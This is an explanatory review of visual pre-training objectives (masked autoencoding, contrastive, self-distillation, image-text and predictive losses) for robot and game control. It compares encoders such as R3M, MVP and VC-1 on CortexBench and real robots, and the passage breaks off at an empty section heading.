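# Does visual pre-training generalise to unfamiliar control tasks? Masked, contrastive and video-based methods on robot and game benchmarks

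## How a vision model is pre-trained and then used for control

Visual pre-training for control means training the vision part of a robot or game-playing agent on images or video before the agent begins to learn its task. The vision part is a neural network, called the encoder, that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A second, usually much smaller network, called the policy, takes the features as input and outputs an action. Computer vision and language processing have worked this way for years. One group trains a large model once on a large amount of general data, and others adapt it with a little data of their own. Robotics researchers adopted the approach in earnest around 2022, but they still disagree about whether it helps when the task or scene is unlike anything in the training data, and about which kind of pre-training works best.

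### From camera image to action

The camera on a robot arm that has to open a microwave might produce a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers. A common encoder, the convolutional network ResNet-50, reduces these to 2,048 features. The policy takes those features, often together with readings from the arm's joints, and outputs a motor command. The arm moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. In the notation of *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the encoder $f$ turns the observation $o_t$ at time $t$ into features $z_t = f(o_t)$, and the policy $\pi$ turns those into an action $a_t = \pi(z_t)$.

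Video games work the same way, except that the network outputs a joystick move instead of a motor command. Researchers usually feed the network several consecutive frames, because a single frame does not show which way an object is moving.

Many newer encoders are vision transformers, which divide the image into small squares called patches. They produce one feature vector for each patch (a patch token) and one that summarises the whole image. A policy can use the summary vector, the patch tokens or both.

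Without pre-training, the agent has to learn both visual processing and control from the same few examples. Pre-training moves most of the visual learning to an earlier stage, where data are easy to collect.

### Why robot data are scarce

A language model learns from text that people had already written for other reasons. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the largest training sets at tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments). No such store of robot experience exists, because a useful record has to pair each camera frame with the command the robot carried out at that moment. These records usually come from teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot by remote control through the same task, such as folding a towel, while a computer logs every joint. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, writes that a person would need about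 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a current vision-language model, whereas the largest teleoperated dataset reported by then held about one year of data.

*COBALT* (2026), which describes a system for teleoperating robots by smartphone, puts the largest robot datasets at around a million recorded trajectories, against billions of images for computer vision. Robot datasets are smaller because demonstrations take so much time, labour and money to collect. DROID, a public dataset of robot manipulation, took 50 collectors twelve months to record 350 hours, according to the dataset comparison in *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Even a cheap teleoperation station costs about 20,000 dollars. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation takes two people and yields about 14 minutes of demonstration per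 person-hour, while one person recording the same tasks done by hand gets about 45 minutes. In finished episodes, the figures are 38 and 214.

At least one company says it has got past this. In November 2025 Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and declared robotics "no longer limited by data". The following year the company's *GEN-1* put the total at half a million hours, or about 57 years, which reduces Goldberg's gap from a factor of 100,000 to a little under 2,000. But the data belong to the company, and a university laboratory has only the public datasets and whatever it can record itself.

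Video of people doing things is easy to find. HumanNet, from which Ma and colleagues drew their training data, contains a million hours of it. But such video does not include the motor commands that would have produced the movement, and recordings labelled with actions are scarce. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) starts from this imbalance. Most pre-training objectives are designed to extract information useful for control from images or video alone.

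### Masked autoencoding

A pre-training objective is a task whose answers are already in the data, so nobody has to label anything. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Training keeps features that help with the task, but other features can disappear without raising the loss. It is therefore useful to ask of each objective what information an encoder could discard while keeping the loss low, and whether a robot would need that information.

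Masked autoencoding (MAE) hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. The method of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cuts an image into patches, removes a random 75% of them and passes only the rest to the encoder. A small second network, the decoder, receives the encoded patches along with placeholders for the gaps, and outputs pixel values. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the decoder's guess, the loss is, up to a constant,

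$$L_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

After pre-training the researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

A 224 by 224 image divided into 16-pixel patches has 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Masking 75% of them hides 147 and leaves 49 visible. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, so the network has to predict 112,896 values from 37,632.

The method hides three quarters of each picture because neighbouring patches of a photograph are so similar that a network could fill a small gap by extending the lines and textures around it, without representing any object. That shortcut mostly fails when so much of the picture is missing. BERT, a language model trained on the same principle, typically hides only 15% of its text.

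The loss weights every hidden pixel equally, so it encourages the encoder to keep the position, shape, colour and texture of the wallpaper as much as those of the objects that matter to the task. A peg that fills a single patch makes up about half a percent of what the loss measures, even if the task is to put a ring over it.

### Contrastive learning, between views and over time

Contrastive learning trains the encoder to give similar features to matching images and dissimilar features to non-matching ones, without reconstructing anything. SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen et al., 2020), makes a matching pair by altering two copies of one photograph, each with its own random crop, colour distortion and blur. It treats every other image in the training batch as a non-match.

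The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced. Write $z$ for the features of an image, $z^+$ for those of its match, and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for all the candidates, meaning the match and $N-1$ non-matches. With a similarity score $s$ and a temperature $\tau$,

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s(z, z_j)/\tau)}$$

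The network in effect answers a multiple-choice question with $N$ candidates, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the match. Suppose there are three candidates, the match scores 2, the other two score 0, and the temperature is 1. The network then gives the match a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + 1) \approx 7.39/9.39 \approx 0.79$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.79 \approx 0.24$. If it gave all three candidates equal probability, the loss would be $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so at 0.5 the same three scores give a loss of about 0.04.

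Contrastive training preserves what the two matching images share and the others lack, so the main design decision is how to choose the pair. Two crops of one photograph tend to have the same colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn nothing about objects. Chen and colleagues therefore distort the colours, which makes colour less useful for matching and lets the encoder discard it. They also measured how much information about rotation is discarded, which matters for control because a robot turning a knob needs to know which way the knob is pointing. After pre-training with rotated copies, they trained a small classifier to guess from the features which of four rotations an image had undergone. It got 25.6% right, barely above chance, using features from the layer where the contrastive loss applies, and 67.6% using features from just before the network's final small module.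 Users of SimCLR discard that module for this reason.

Video supplies another kind of match: two frames close together in time. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, pair each frame with one shortly after it, under random image alterations, and call this Augmented Temporal Contrast. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, make the test harder by adding a decoy from the same clip. They take three frames in order, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and one frame from a different video, with features $z'$:

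$$L_{\text{time}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(z_i, z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i, z_j)} + e^{S(z_i, z_k)} + e^{S(z_i, z')}}$$

Here $S$ is the negative distance between two feature vectors. The decoy $k$ makes the encoder use something that changes between frames. Kitchen tiles can distinguish one video from another, but they appear in frames $i$, $j$ and $k$, so they can't separate the near frame from the far one.

Changes between video frames may have nothing to do with the task. Misra and colleagues distinguish the agent's state from background movement that the agent doesn't affect, such as geese wandering behind a pavement. An encoder can reduce the temporal contrastive loss by tracking the geese.

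### Self-distillation

Contrastive learning uses non-matching images to prevent collapse, in which an encoder gives every image the same features. If training only required matching images to have similar features, a collapsed encoder would score perfectly. Self-distillation prevents collapse without using non-matching images.

The best-known version is DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image. Each outputs a probability distribution over $K$ categories, which have no meaning fixed in advance. The student's loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution $P_t$ on crop $x$ and its own distribution $P_s$ on crop $x'$:

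$$L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t^{(k)}(x)\, \log P_s^{(k)}(x')$$

Only the student is trained on this loss. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta_s$, updated at each step by $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$. The factor $\lambda$ starts at 0.996, so each step at first moves the teacher 0.4% of the way towards the student, and it rises to 1 over training. To guard against collapse, a running mean is subtracted from the teacher's output, which keeps one category from dominating for every image, and a low temperature keeps the distribution from becoming uniform.

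The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. A crop that shows just a dog's ear has to produce the same output as one that shows most of the dog, which favours features that relate parts of an object to the whole. Caron and colleagues found that the features capture the layout of the scene and the boundaries of objects, although the network was not trained on object outlines. This information is useful for controlling a gripper.

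### Matching images to text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes its matching pairs from the web: an image and its caption. An image encoder produces a feature vector $x_i$ for each image and a text encoder a vector $y_i$ for each caption, both scaled to length 1. The loss is InfoNCE in both directions, picking the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. For a batch of $B$ pairs,

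$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

where $t$ is a learned scale that does the work of $1/\tau$. In SigLIP, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replace the contest among captions with a separate yes-or-no question about every possible pair:

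$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log \sigma\big(m_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one. Nearly all the pairs in a batch are false, so the learned offset $b$ starts at −10, which makes the model initially predict that pairs are false. The change is mostly an engineering one. It saves memory and gave better results in batches of fewer than about 16,000 pairs, while the two losses performed nearly equally well in larger batches.

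Either loss rewards features that predict the words people attach to pictures. People write "a mug on a desk" but rarely mention which way the handle points, so training on captions alone does little to make an encoder keep that detail.

### Predicting the future, and predicting the action

Future prediction trains the network to produce a later frame from the present one. In the version that Misra and colleagues call forward modelling, the encoder turns frame $x_t$ into features, and a predictor $g$ uses them to guess the frame $k$ steps ahead. With squared error, the loss that they use in practice,

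$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \lVert g(f(x_t), k) - x_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

A common variant predicts the features of the later frame instead, as computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder, $\bar{f}$:

$$L_{\text{feature}} = \lVert g(f(x_t), k) - \bar{f}(x_{t+k}) \rVert^2$$

Van den Oord and colleagues argued in 2018 for predicting features instead of pixels. An image may hold thousands of bits of information, while identifying its main object among 1,024 classes takes only 10, so a network that predicts pixels uses most of its capacity on detail. Squared error also produces blurry predictions when the future is uncertain. If a ball may bounce left or right, the prediction with the smallest expected error is an average of both outcomes. Pixel targets do have one advantage over features, in that they cannot collapse, because the encoder cannot change the target frame.

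Future prediction overlaps with temporal contrast. Van den Oord and colleagues predict future features, then use InfoNCE to score how well the prediction picks out the true future among decoys. They argue that predicting further ahead forces the encoder towards "slow features", such as the objects in a scene, because fine detail no longer carries over between the two moments.

Inverse dynamics turns the puzzle round. The network receives two consecutive observations and has to name the action that came between them:

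$$L_{\text{inverse}} = -\log p\big(a_t \mid f(o_t), f(o_{t+1})\big)$$

This form of the loss applies to a fixed set of actions, such as joystick moves. For continuous motor commands, it is replaced by squared error. Encoding the geese no longer helps, because their position doesn't help predict what the agent did. But the same is true of an obstacle the agent never touches, and a robot has to avoid obstacles. Inverse dynamics also needs recorded actions, which web video lacks.

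Released encoders are often trained with several of these objectives at once. R3M combines temporal contrast with a language-matching loss and a penalty that pushes features towards zero, so a good result for R3M is not clear evidence that temporal contrast works well.

### Frozen or fine-tuned

A pre-trained encoder can be either frozen or fine-tuned when it is used in an agent. Freezing keeps the encoder's weights fixed while the policy learns, whereas fine-tuning also updates the encoder based on errors in the control task. R3M and MVP (a robotics encoder trained by masked autoencoding) both appeared in 2022 as frozen modules intended for many tasks.

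Freezing the encoder takes less compute than fine-tuning it and avoids the risk of overfitting it to a small set of demonstrations. It is also the stricter test of pre-training, because training on the control task cannot add information missing from the features. Fine-tuning can recover information that pre-training left out or encoded in a form that is hard to use.

Whether encoders are frozen or fine-tuned can change which one looks better. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the depth of the MAE decoder and tested the resulting encoders on image classification. With the encoder frozen and a linear classifier on top, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5% as the decoder grew from one block to eight. With fine-tuning, it rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%. Control may differ from image classification, but these results are a good reason to say how the policy will use an encoder when describing its quality.

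In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe fine-tuning their models to new games. However, they keep the encoder's weights fixed and train only the layers above it, which this report calls frozen use.

### Demonstrations or rewards

The policy can learn in two main ways. Behaviour cloning trains it to copy recorded demonstrations. If an expert took action $a_t^e$ on seeing $o_t^e$, the loss is

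$$L_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_t^e - \pi(f(o_t^e)) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recordings. This takes very little data. Nair and colleagues used 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations per task in two of their three simulators, and under ten minutes of demonstration per task on a real arm. The weakness is drift. A small mistake takes the robot into a position that no demonstration covers, and the next action is then likely to be worse.

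Reinforcement learning dispenses with the expert. The agent tries things, receives rewards $R$ from the environment, and adjusts its policy to maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(o_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The agent can recover from its own mistakes because it has practised making them. But it needs far more attempts, and the results vary a lot from run to run. Hu and colleagues trained each policy six times with different random seeds for reinforcement learning, against three for behaviour cloning.

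They also tested an in-between method, in which the encoder supplies the reward. One simple form is $-\lVert f(o_t) - f(o_{\text{goal}}) \rVert^2$, which increases as the features of the current image get closer to those of a picture of the finished task. This places a stricter requirement on the encoder, because its features must not only contain the angle of the microwave door but also get closer to the goal features as the door opens.

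### How researchers score success

In robotics the standard measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task. Hu and colleagues run each trained policy 100 times. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Real robots are slow, so they are tested on fewer trials. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* reports 28 per task, which raises the standard error to about 9 points at the same true rate. Small differences between encoders on a single task are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

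Reported success rates also depend on when policies are tested. Nair and colleagues tested each policy every 1,000 steps over 20,000 training steps and reported the best result. Taking the highest of twenty noisy results inflates the success rate for every encoder, so their figures are not comparable with those measured at the end of training.

Games produce scores instead, on very different scales, so researchers express each score relative to a reference agent's and then average over games. One extreme result can dominate a plain average. If eight relative scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 9.0, the mean is 1.5, although seven of the eight are below 1. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, here 0.3 to 0.6, which gives 0.45. Hu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both report the IQM. However, an agent that fails completely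 on its two worst games gets the same IQM as one that merely does badly on them, which is a drawback when the question is about failure in unfamiliar conditions.

### What counts as unfamiliar

Papers often describe an encoder as generalising to unseen environments or tasks, but the meaning of this claim varies.

The images in a control task are sometimes unlike the pre-training images. None of the 14 encoders that Hu and colleagues compared had images from the simulated test environments in its training data. The environments are therefore new to the encoders, but not to the policies, which train in them.

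Most studies in this literature test the encoder on new tasks but train a new policy for each one. Nair and colleagues evaluate R3M on 12 simulated tasks that were not part of pre-training, but they train each policy on demonstrations of the task. Kim and colleagues use games of increasing novelty, from the 50 Atari games used in pre-training to unfamiliar games in familiar genres and then games with new mechanics. Their agents also train on each game, with either 50,000 frames of expert play or 50,000 steps of practice. These studies test whether the encoder transfers, meaning that its features give a new policy a better start, but not whether an agent can do a task it was never trained to do.

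The second kind of test is rarer. Ma and colleagues come close to it by training a model further on 15 robot tasks and then measuring how well it predicts the recorded actions on 25 other tasks. But their main score is prediction error, and a model with low error on recorded actions may still fail to complete the task.

In a visual shift, the task stays the same but the scene changes after training, such as when somebody turns off a lamp, swaps the tablecloth or leaves a cereal box next to the mug. The policy is not retrained, so the features have to remain usable as they are. An encoder can work very well for training policies on new tasks and still fail this test, because a policy trained in one kitchen may come to rely on features that mostly describe that kitchen.

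Finally, the robot's body can change. A frozen encoder outputs no motor commands, so a different arm mostly changes the images it receives. Nair and colleagues could therefore use R3M, which was trained on video of human hands, with a Franka arm once they had recorded demonstrations on that arm. A change of body is harder to handle for models that learn actions during pre-training, because a five-fingered hand and a two-fingered gripper do not share a set of commands. Ma and colleagues estimate hand poses from the video, convert them into gripper positions, and then train the model further on data from the robot.

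## The view that one frozen encoder can serve many tasks

A frozen encoder can in principle serve any robot that has a camera, and in 2022 several research groups set out to release one that others could use unchanged. Nair and colleagues followed the example of BERT and the vision networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Researchers download such networks and reuse them for tasks as different as cancer detection, but robotics had no equivalent.

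The case for a shared encoder rests on the shortage of robot data. Fifty demonstrations of closing a fridge might show one fridge in one room under one set of lights, while videos of people at home show many fridges. An encoder has to learn things from these videos that hardly depend on which robot will use it, such as where objects are and where one ends and the next begins. Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, compare a shared encoder to an animal's visual cortex, which serves all the animal's tasks. They offer the comparison as motivation and don't claim that their networks resemble a brain.

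### Encoders borrowed from computer vision

Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this idea in *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*. They froze standard vision networks, none designed for robots, and trained policies on them by behaviour cloning in four simulated domains. In Habitat, an agent moves through scans of real rooms to the place shown in a goal image. In DeepMind Control, simple jointed bodies walk, spin or reach. In Adroit, a robotic hand turns a pen or carries a ball, and in Franka Kitchen, an arm opens doors and turns knobs. The policies learned from 25 to 100 demonstrations per task, except in Habitat, where they had 10,000 per scene.

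The encoders included CLIP, networks trained to label ImageNet photographs, and MoCo, a contrastive method that, like SimCLR, matches altered copies of the same photograph. For comparison, Parisi and colleagues also trained policies on the true state, the simulator's exact positions and angles, which a real robot would have to estimate.

Every pre-trained encoder beat an encoder trained from scratch together with the policy. No encoder was best in all four domains. MoCo did best on average. In Habitat it performed as well as the true state, but no encoder did so in the other three domains.

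Parisi and colleagues first suspected that the photographs looked too different from the simulators, but encoders trained on images from the simulators did no better. They then examined what the encoders had learned to ignore. MoCo normally trains on copies of images that have been both cropped and recoloured, so they trained versions with only one kind of alteration. Cropping alone worked at least as well as the full set of alterations, while recolouring alone did much worse everywhere except DeepMind Control. An encoder that ignores colour may be good at naming objects, since a mug can be any colour, but a policy may need colour to find the right mug.

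Performance also depended on which stage of the encoder supplied the features. Later stages of a ResNet keep more information about what an object is and less about exactly where it is. Features from the last stage worked best for navigation in Habitat, while features from earlier stages worked best in the three domains that require finer control. When Parisi and colleagues combined features from the last three stages of the crop-only MoCo encoder, policies using them were competitive with policies given the true state in all four domains and outperformed them in Franka Kitchen.

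Features from a picture can beat the exact state, even though the state contains all the information, because a network learns more easily from some forms of that information than from others. A rotation, for example, can be written as three angles or as four coordinates. The true state is therefore a demanding baseline but not an upper limit on performance. Parisi and colleagues arrived at their combined encoder by comparing results in the same four domains in which they then reported its success, so its usefulness in a fifth was still a conjecture.

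### Adding time and language

Nair and colleagues wanted an encoder that had learned from people handling objects, so they trained R3M on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of first-person video recorded in over 70 places around the world. The clips come with short written descriptions of what the person is doing.

They chose their objective based on what they thought a robot needs. A robot changes the scene as it works, so they used temporal contrast to make the features register change. Language helps to separate the changes that matter from background movement, because a description such as "putting the apple on the plate" mentions the apple and the plate but not the curtains. They also wanted compact features, on the theory that a policy with fewer active inputs is less likely to fail when it drifts away from the demonstrations.

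The language part of R3M differs from CLIP, which matches a caption to a single picture. A small network $G$ receives the features $z_0$ of a clip's first frame, the features of a later frame, and the description $l$. It outputs a score for how far the change between the two frames completes the description. With frame $i$ earlier than frame $j$, and with primes marking frames from another video, the loss is essentially

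$$L_{\text{lang}} = -\log \frac{e^{G(z_0, z_j, l)}}{e^{G(z_0, z_j, l)} + e^{G(z_0, z_i, l)} + e^{G(z'_0, z'_j, l)}}$$

The score has to rise as the apple gets closer to the plate and be low for a video of somebody folding a towel. The encoder can lower the loss only by keeping information about how close the apple is to the plate.

On 12 tasks in MetaWorld (a simulated table-top arm), Franka Kitchen and Adroit, policies using the frozen R3M encoder succeeded 62% of the time on average. This was over 20 percentage points higher than training from scratch and over 10 points higher than using CLIP, MoCo or a network trained on ImageNet labels. R3M was best on 11 of the 12 tasks.

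Removing the language loss lowered the average from 62.4% to 53.2%, while removing either the cropping or the sparsity penalty lowered it by two or three points. The comparison is good evidence that the language loss helps, but because every version kept temporal contrast, it doesn't show how much temporal contrast contributes.

Nair and colleagues also tested a Franka arm in a graduate student's apartment, giving it 20 demonstrations of each of five chores. The arm succeeded in 28 of 50 trials with R3M and 12 of 50 with CLIP. The results were close for shutting a drawer, which it did eight times out of ten with R3M and seven with CLIP. With R3M it put the lettuce in the pan six times and folded the towel four times, but it never did either with CLIP.

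### Masking

Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues at Berkeley (2022) reached a similar position with a different training objective, masked autoencoding. In *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, they trained MVP on about 700,000 images, mostly frames from videos of people using their hands.

The MVP team preferred masking because it requires fewer decisions about what an encoder should ignore. In contrastive learning, the researcher chooses how to alter the images, and each choice is a guess about what later tasks will not need. The colour result of Parisi and colleagues is an example of a wrong guess. Masking worked with few alterations beyond cropping. It also assumes less about what the pictures contain. Two crops of an ImageNet photograph usually show parts of the same central object, but two crops of a cluttered kitchen may show a kettle and a chair, and a contrastive loss would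 still push their features together. MVP also needed no text, unlike R3M and CLIP.

Masking also encourages an encoder to keep detail. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues suggested in a second paper, *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training* (2022), that MVP captures spatial structure more precisely than CLIP. That would explain why MVP's lead grew when they moved from bare tables to more varied objects and scenes.

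The first paper tested MVP with reinforcement learning on eight simulated tasks, using an arm with either a gripper or a four-fingered hand. On seven tasks, MVP beat an encoder of the same design trained on ImageNet labels, by up to 80 percentage points, and it tied on the eighth. On five tasks, it came close to policies that received the true state.

Xiao and colleagues also tried training the encoder together with the policy on one picking task. This took eight GPUs instead of one, and training was unstable. Every run ended with a zero success rate, whether the encoder started from random weights or from MVP's. They suspected that the reward signal was too noisy to train such a large network and that it damaged what the encoder had already learned. At the time, these results were a strong practical argument for freezing the encoder.

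One of their experiments tested a visual shift. They trained a policy to pick up a blue box, then put a second object beside the box without retraining the policy. A green box or a blue ball reduced success only slightly. With a larger blue box, success fell to about 50%, which suggests that the robot was choosing between the boxes at random. The robot's only camera was on its wrist, and from there a large box far away can look like a small one nearby.

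For the second paper, the group enlarged the training set to 4.5 million images: 2.6 million frames from Ego4D, 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and the original 700,000. The largest encoder had 307 million weights, about 14 times as many as the first MVP. They froze it and trained policies by behaviour cloning on a low-cost real arm, with up to 80 demonstrations per task. The six tasks ranged from reaching for a block to lifting a detergent bottle out of a full sink. Because the arm became less precise after hours of use, they placed the object at one of 16 measured positions and tested every encoder there before moving it to the next.

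The paper reports improvements of "up to 75%" over CLIP and "up to 81%" over training from scratch. The first figure is the difference in percentage points on the most favourable task, picking up fruit, where MVP succeeded in 93.8% of trials (15 of 16) and CLIP in 18.8% (3 of 16). It is not a relative gain or an average. The second figure was presumably calculated the same way, since 13 trials out of 16 is 81%. MVP's 93.8% came from a mid-sized encoder with 86 million weights, which the group used to keep the comparison with CLIP fair. The version with 307 million weights succeeded in every trial of the same task.

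Larger encoders helped only when trained on more images. When Radosavovic and colleagues used the original 700,000 images, an encoder with 86 million weights did no better than one with 22 million. With 4.5 million images, the larger encoder did better, and the largest did better still, especially at the cluttered sink. They also used the approach with a four-fingered hand. After training to touch eight objects, it succeeded about half the time, both with those objects and with 45 new ones. They acknowledge that most of the objects were toys in a tidy laboratory.

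### One benchmark for all of them

By the end of 2022, each group had compared the two encoders and found its own to be better. Radosavovic and colleagues measured a 31.3% success rate for R3M at picking up fruit, a third of MVP's rate. Nair and colleagues measured 27.0% for MVP in Franka Kitchen, about half of R3M's 53.1%. The robots, cameras and policies all differed, so both results could be correct.

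Majumdar and colleagues built CortexBench, a set of 17 tasks from seven existing suites, to compare encoders under fixed conditions. Besides Adroit, MetaWorld and DeepMind Control, it includes TriFinger, in which three robotic fingers push a cube. In ObjectNav an agent searches an unfamiliar building for a named object, in ImageNav it searches for the spot shown in a picture, and in Mobile Pick a wheeled robot must drive up to an object and pick it up. Policies are trained by each suite's usual method, which ranges from behaviour cloning on 25 demonstrations to reinforcement learning over 500 million steps.

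They also trained their own encoder, VC-1, with the same objective and size as the largest MVP model. Its 5.6 million training images include the kinds of data MVP used, plus filmed tours of houses. The table gives average scores, mostly success rates in per cent. The first column shows a vision transformer trained from scratch on each task, and the last two show adapted versions of VC-1.

| Suite | From scratch | R3M | CLIP | MVP (largest) | VC-1, frozen | VC-1, fine-tuned | VC-1, more masking |
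|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit | 44.0 | 73.3 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 59.3 | 15.9 | 72.0 |
| MetaWorld | 49.9 | 96.0 | 75.5 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 22.7 | 96.0 |
| DeepMind Control | 43.5 | 81.1 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 6.7 | 80.9 |
| TriFinger | 56.1 | 69.2 | 62.0 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| ObjectNav | 28.5 | 22.7 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| ImageNav | 62.5 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 81.6 | 67.0 |
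| Mobile Pick | 47.6 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 74.0 | 62.4 |
| Mean | 47.4 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 48.5 | 73.8 |

Both groups had been partly right. R3M led by a wide margin on Adroit, MetaWorld and DeepMind Control, but it did worse than training from scratch on the three suites that involve moving around a building. On ImageNav it also did worse than a frozen encoder with random weights, which scored 42.1%. An encoder that does very well on one family of tasks can therefore be worse than no pre-training on another.

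VC-1 had the highest average score of the frozen encoders, but it was only 1.2 points above MVP. It beat CLIP and training from scratch on every suite, which is the best support in these results for a general encoder. But Majumdar and colleagues concluded that no encoder, including VC-1, was "universally dominant", and that encoders tend to do best on the kind of task they were designed for.

### More data and larger encoders

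Since no existing encoder was good at everything, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether a larger one trained on more data would be. They trained masked autoencoders in two sizes, 86 million and 307 million weights, on five mixtures of data. The larger size had a higher average score with every mixture, by 1.3 to 3.3 points.

For the larger encoder, variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than quantity. Ego4D alone gave an average of 63.5. Adding about 750,000 frames of people handling objects, of which Ego4D already has many, raised the average to 64.4, while adding a similar number of frames from house tours raised it to 67.1. Adding both gave 67.2, and adding ImageNet as well gave 68.7.

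These average gains are small. The standard errors on Adroit and MetaWorld are about one to five points, so some of the differences between mixtures on a single suite are probably noise. The encoder trained without house tours or ImageNet was the best of the group on Mobile Pick, scoring 68.6 against 63.2 for VC-1. Doubling the number of images from 2.8 to 5.6 million added about five points but didn't produce an encoder that was best at everything. Radosavovic and colleagues had found that performance rose steadily with scale, but only on a few manipulation tasks.

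### Adapting the encoder

The last two columns of the table show the results when Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned VC-1 on the control task instead of keeping it frozen. Scores rose by 7 to 11 points on ObjectNav, ImageNav and Mobile Pick, where training data are plentiful. Scores fell sharply on Adroit, MetaWorld and DeepMind Control, the last from 66.9 to 6.7. Majumdar and colleagues attribute these drops to overfitting, because in those suites an encoder with 307 million weights had at most 50,000 frames to learn from.

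For such cases they had a gentler method, which was to continue masked autoencoding on images from the task, freeze the encoder again, and only then train the policy. With this method, VC-1 made up most of its deficit to R3M on Adroit and matched R3M on MetaWorld and DeepMind Control, but its scores on the navigation suites fell by a few points.

Using the better of the two methods for each suite gives an average of 79.0, about ten points above the frozen VC-1. Adaptation therefore improved the average by roughly twice as much as doubling the pre-training data did. But it gives up part of the promised benefit of a single frozen encoder, since every user has to train an encoder for each task and tune the settings. On TriFinger, masked autoencoding on the task's own images from random weights scored 80.4, practically the same as the adapted VC-1, so general pre-training contributed almost nothing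 there.

### Simulated scores and real robots

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), who include some of the same researchers, tested five encoders on three kinds of real robot in over 110 hours of trials. Their navigation experiment gave the strongest single result for the frozen encoder. They trained policies entirely in simulation, in 800 scanned scenes, then tested them on a wheeled robot in a real apartment, so both the building and the move from simulation to reality were new to the policies. The robot reached its goal in nine of ten trips with the frozen VC-1, but in only one of ten with an encoder trained from scratch. Pre-training alone was not enough, however, since the robot succeeded in only two of ten trips with R3M and two of ten with CLIP.

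The results on manipulation tasks were less encouraging. Almost all policies trained on simulated demonstrations failed on the real arm, whichever encoder they used, and the success rate at reaching a target and picking up a bottle was zero for all five encoders. Policies trained on real demonstrations worked, but the best encoder again depended on the task.

Silwal and colleagues also found that scores on CortexBench were a poor guide to success on the real robots, with a correlation of −0.475 over four tasks. All five encoders scored 100% at opening a drawer in MetaWorld, while success with a real drawer ranged from 27% to 67%. One likely reason is that CortexBench reports the best policy found during training, and identifying that policy on a real robot would take a great deal of extra testing. When the team built simulations that matched the real set-up, used the same number of demonstrations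 and tested the final policy instead of the best, the correlation rose to about 0.9. Simulation can therefore be informative about encoders, but VC-1's 1.2-point lead on CortexBench is a weak reason to choose it for a robot.

### From a shared encoder to a shared model

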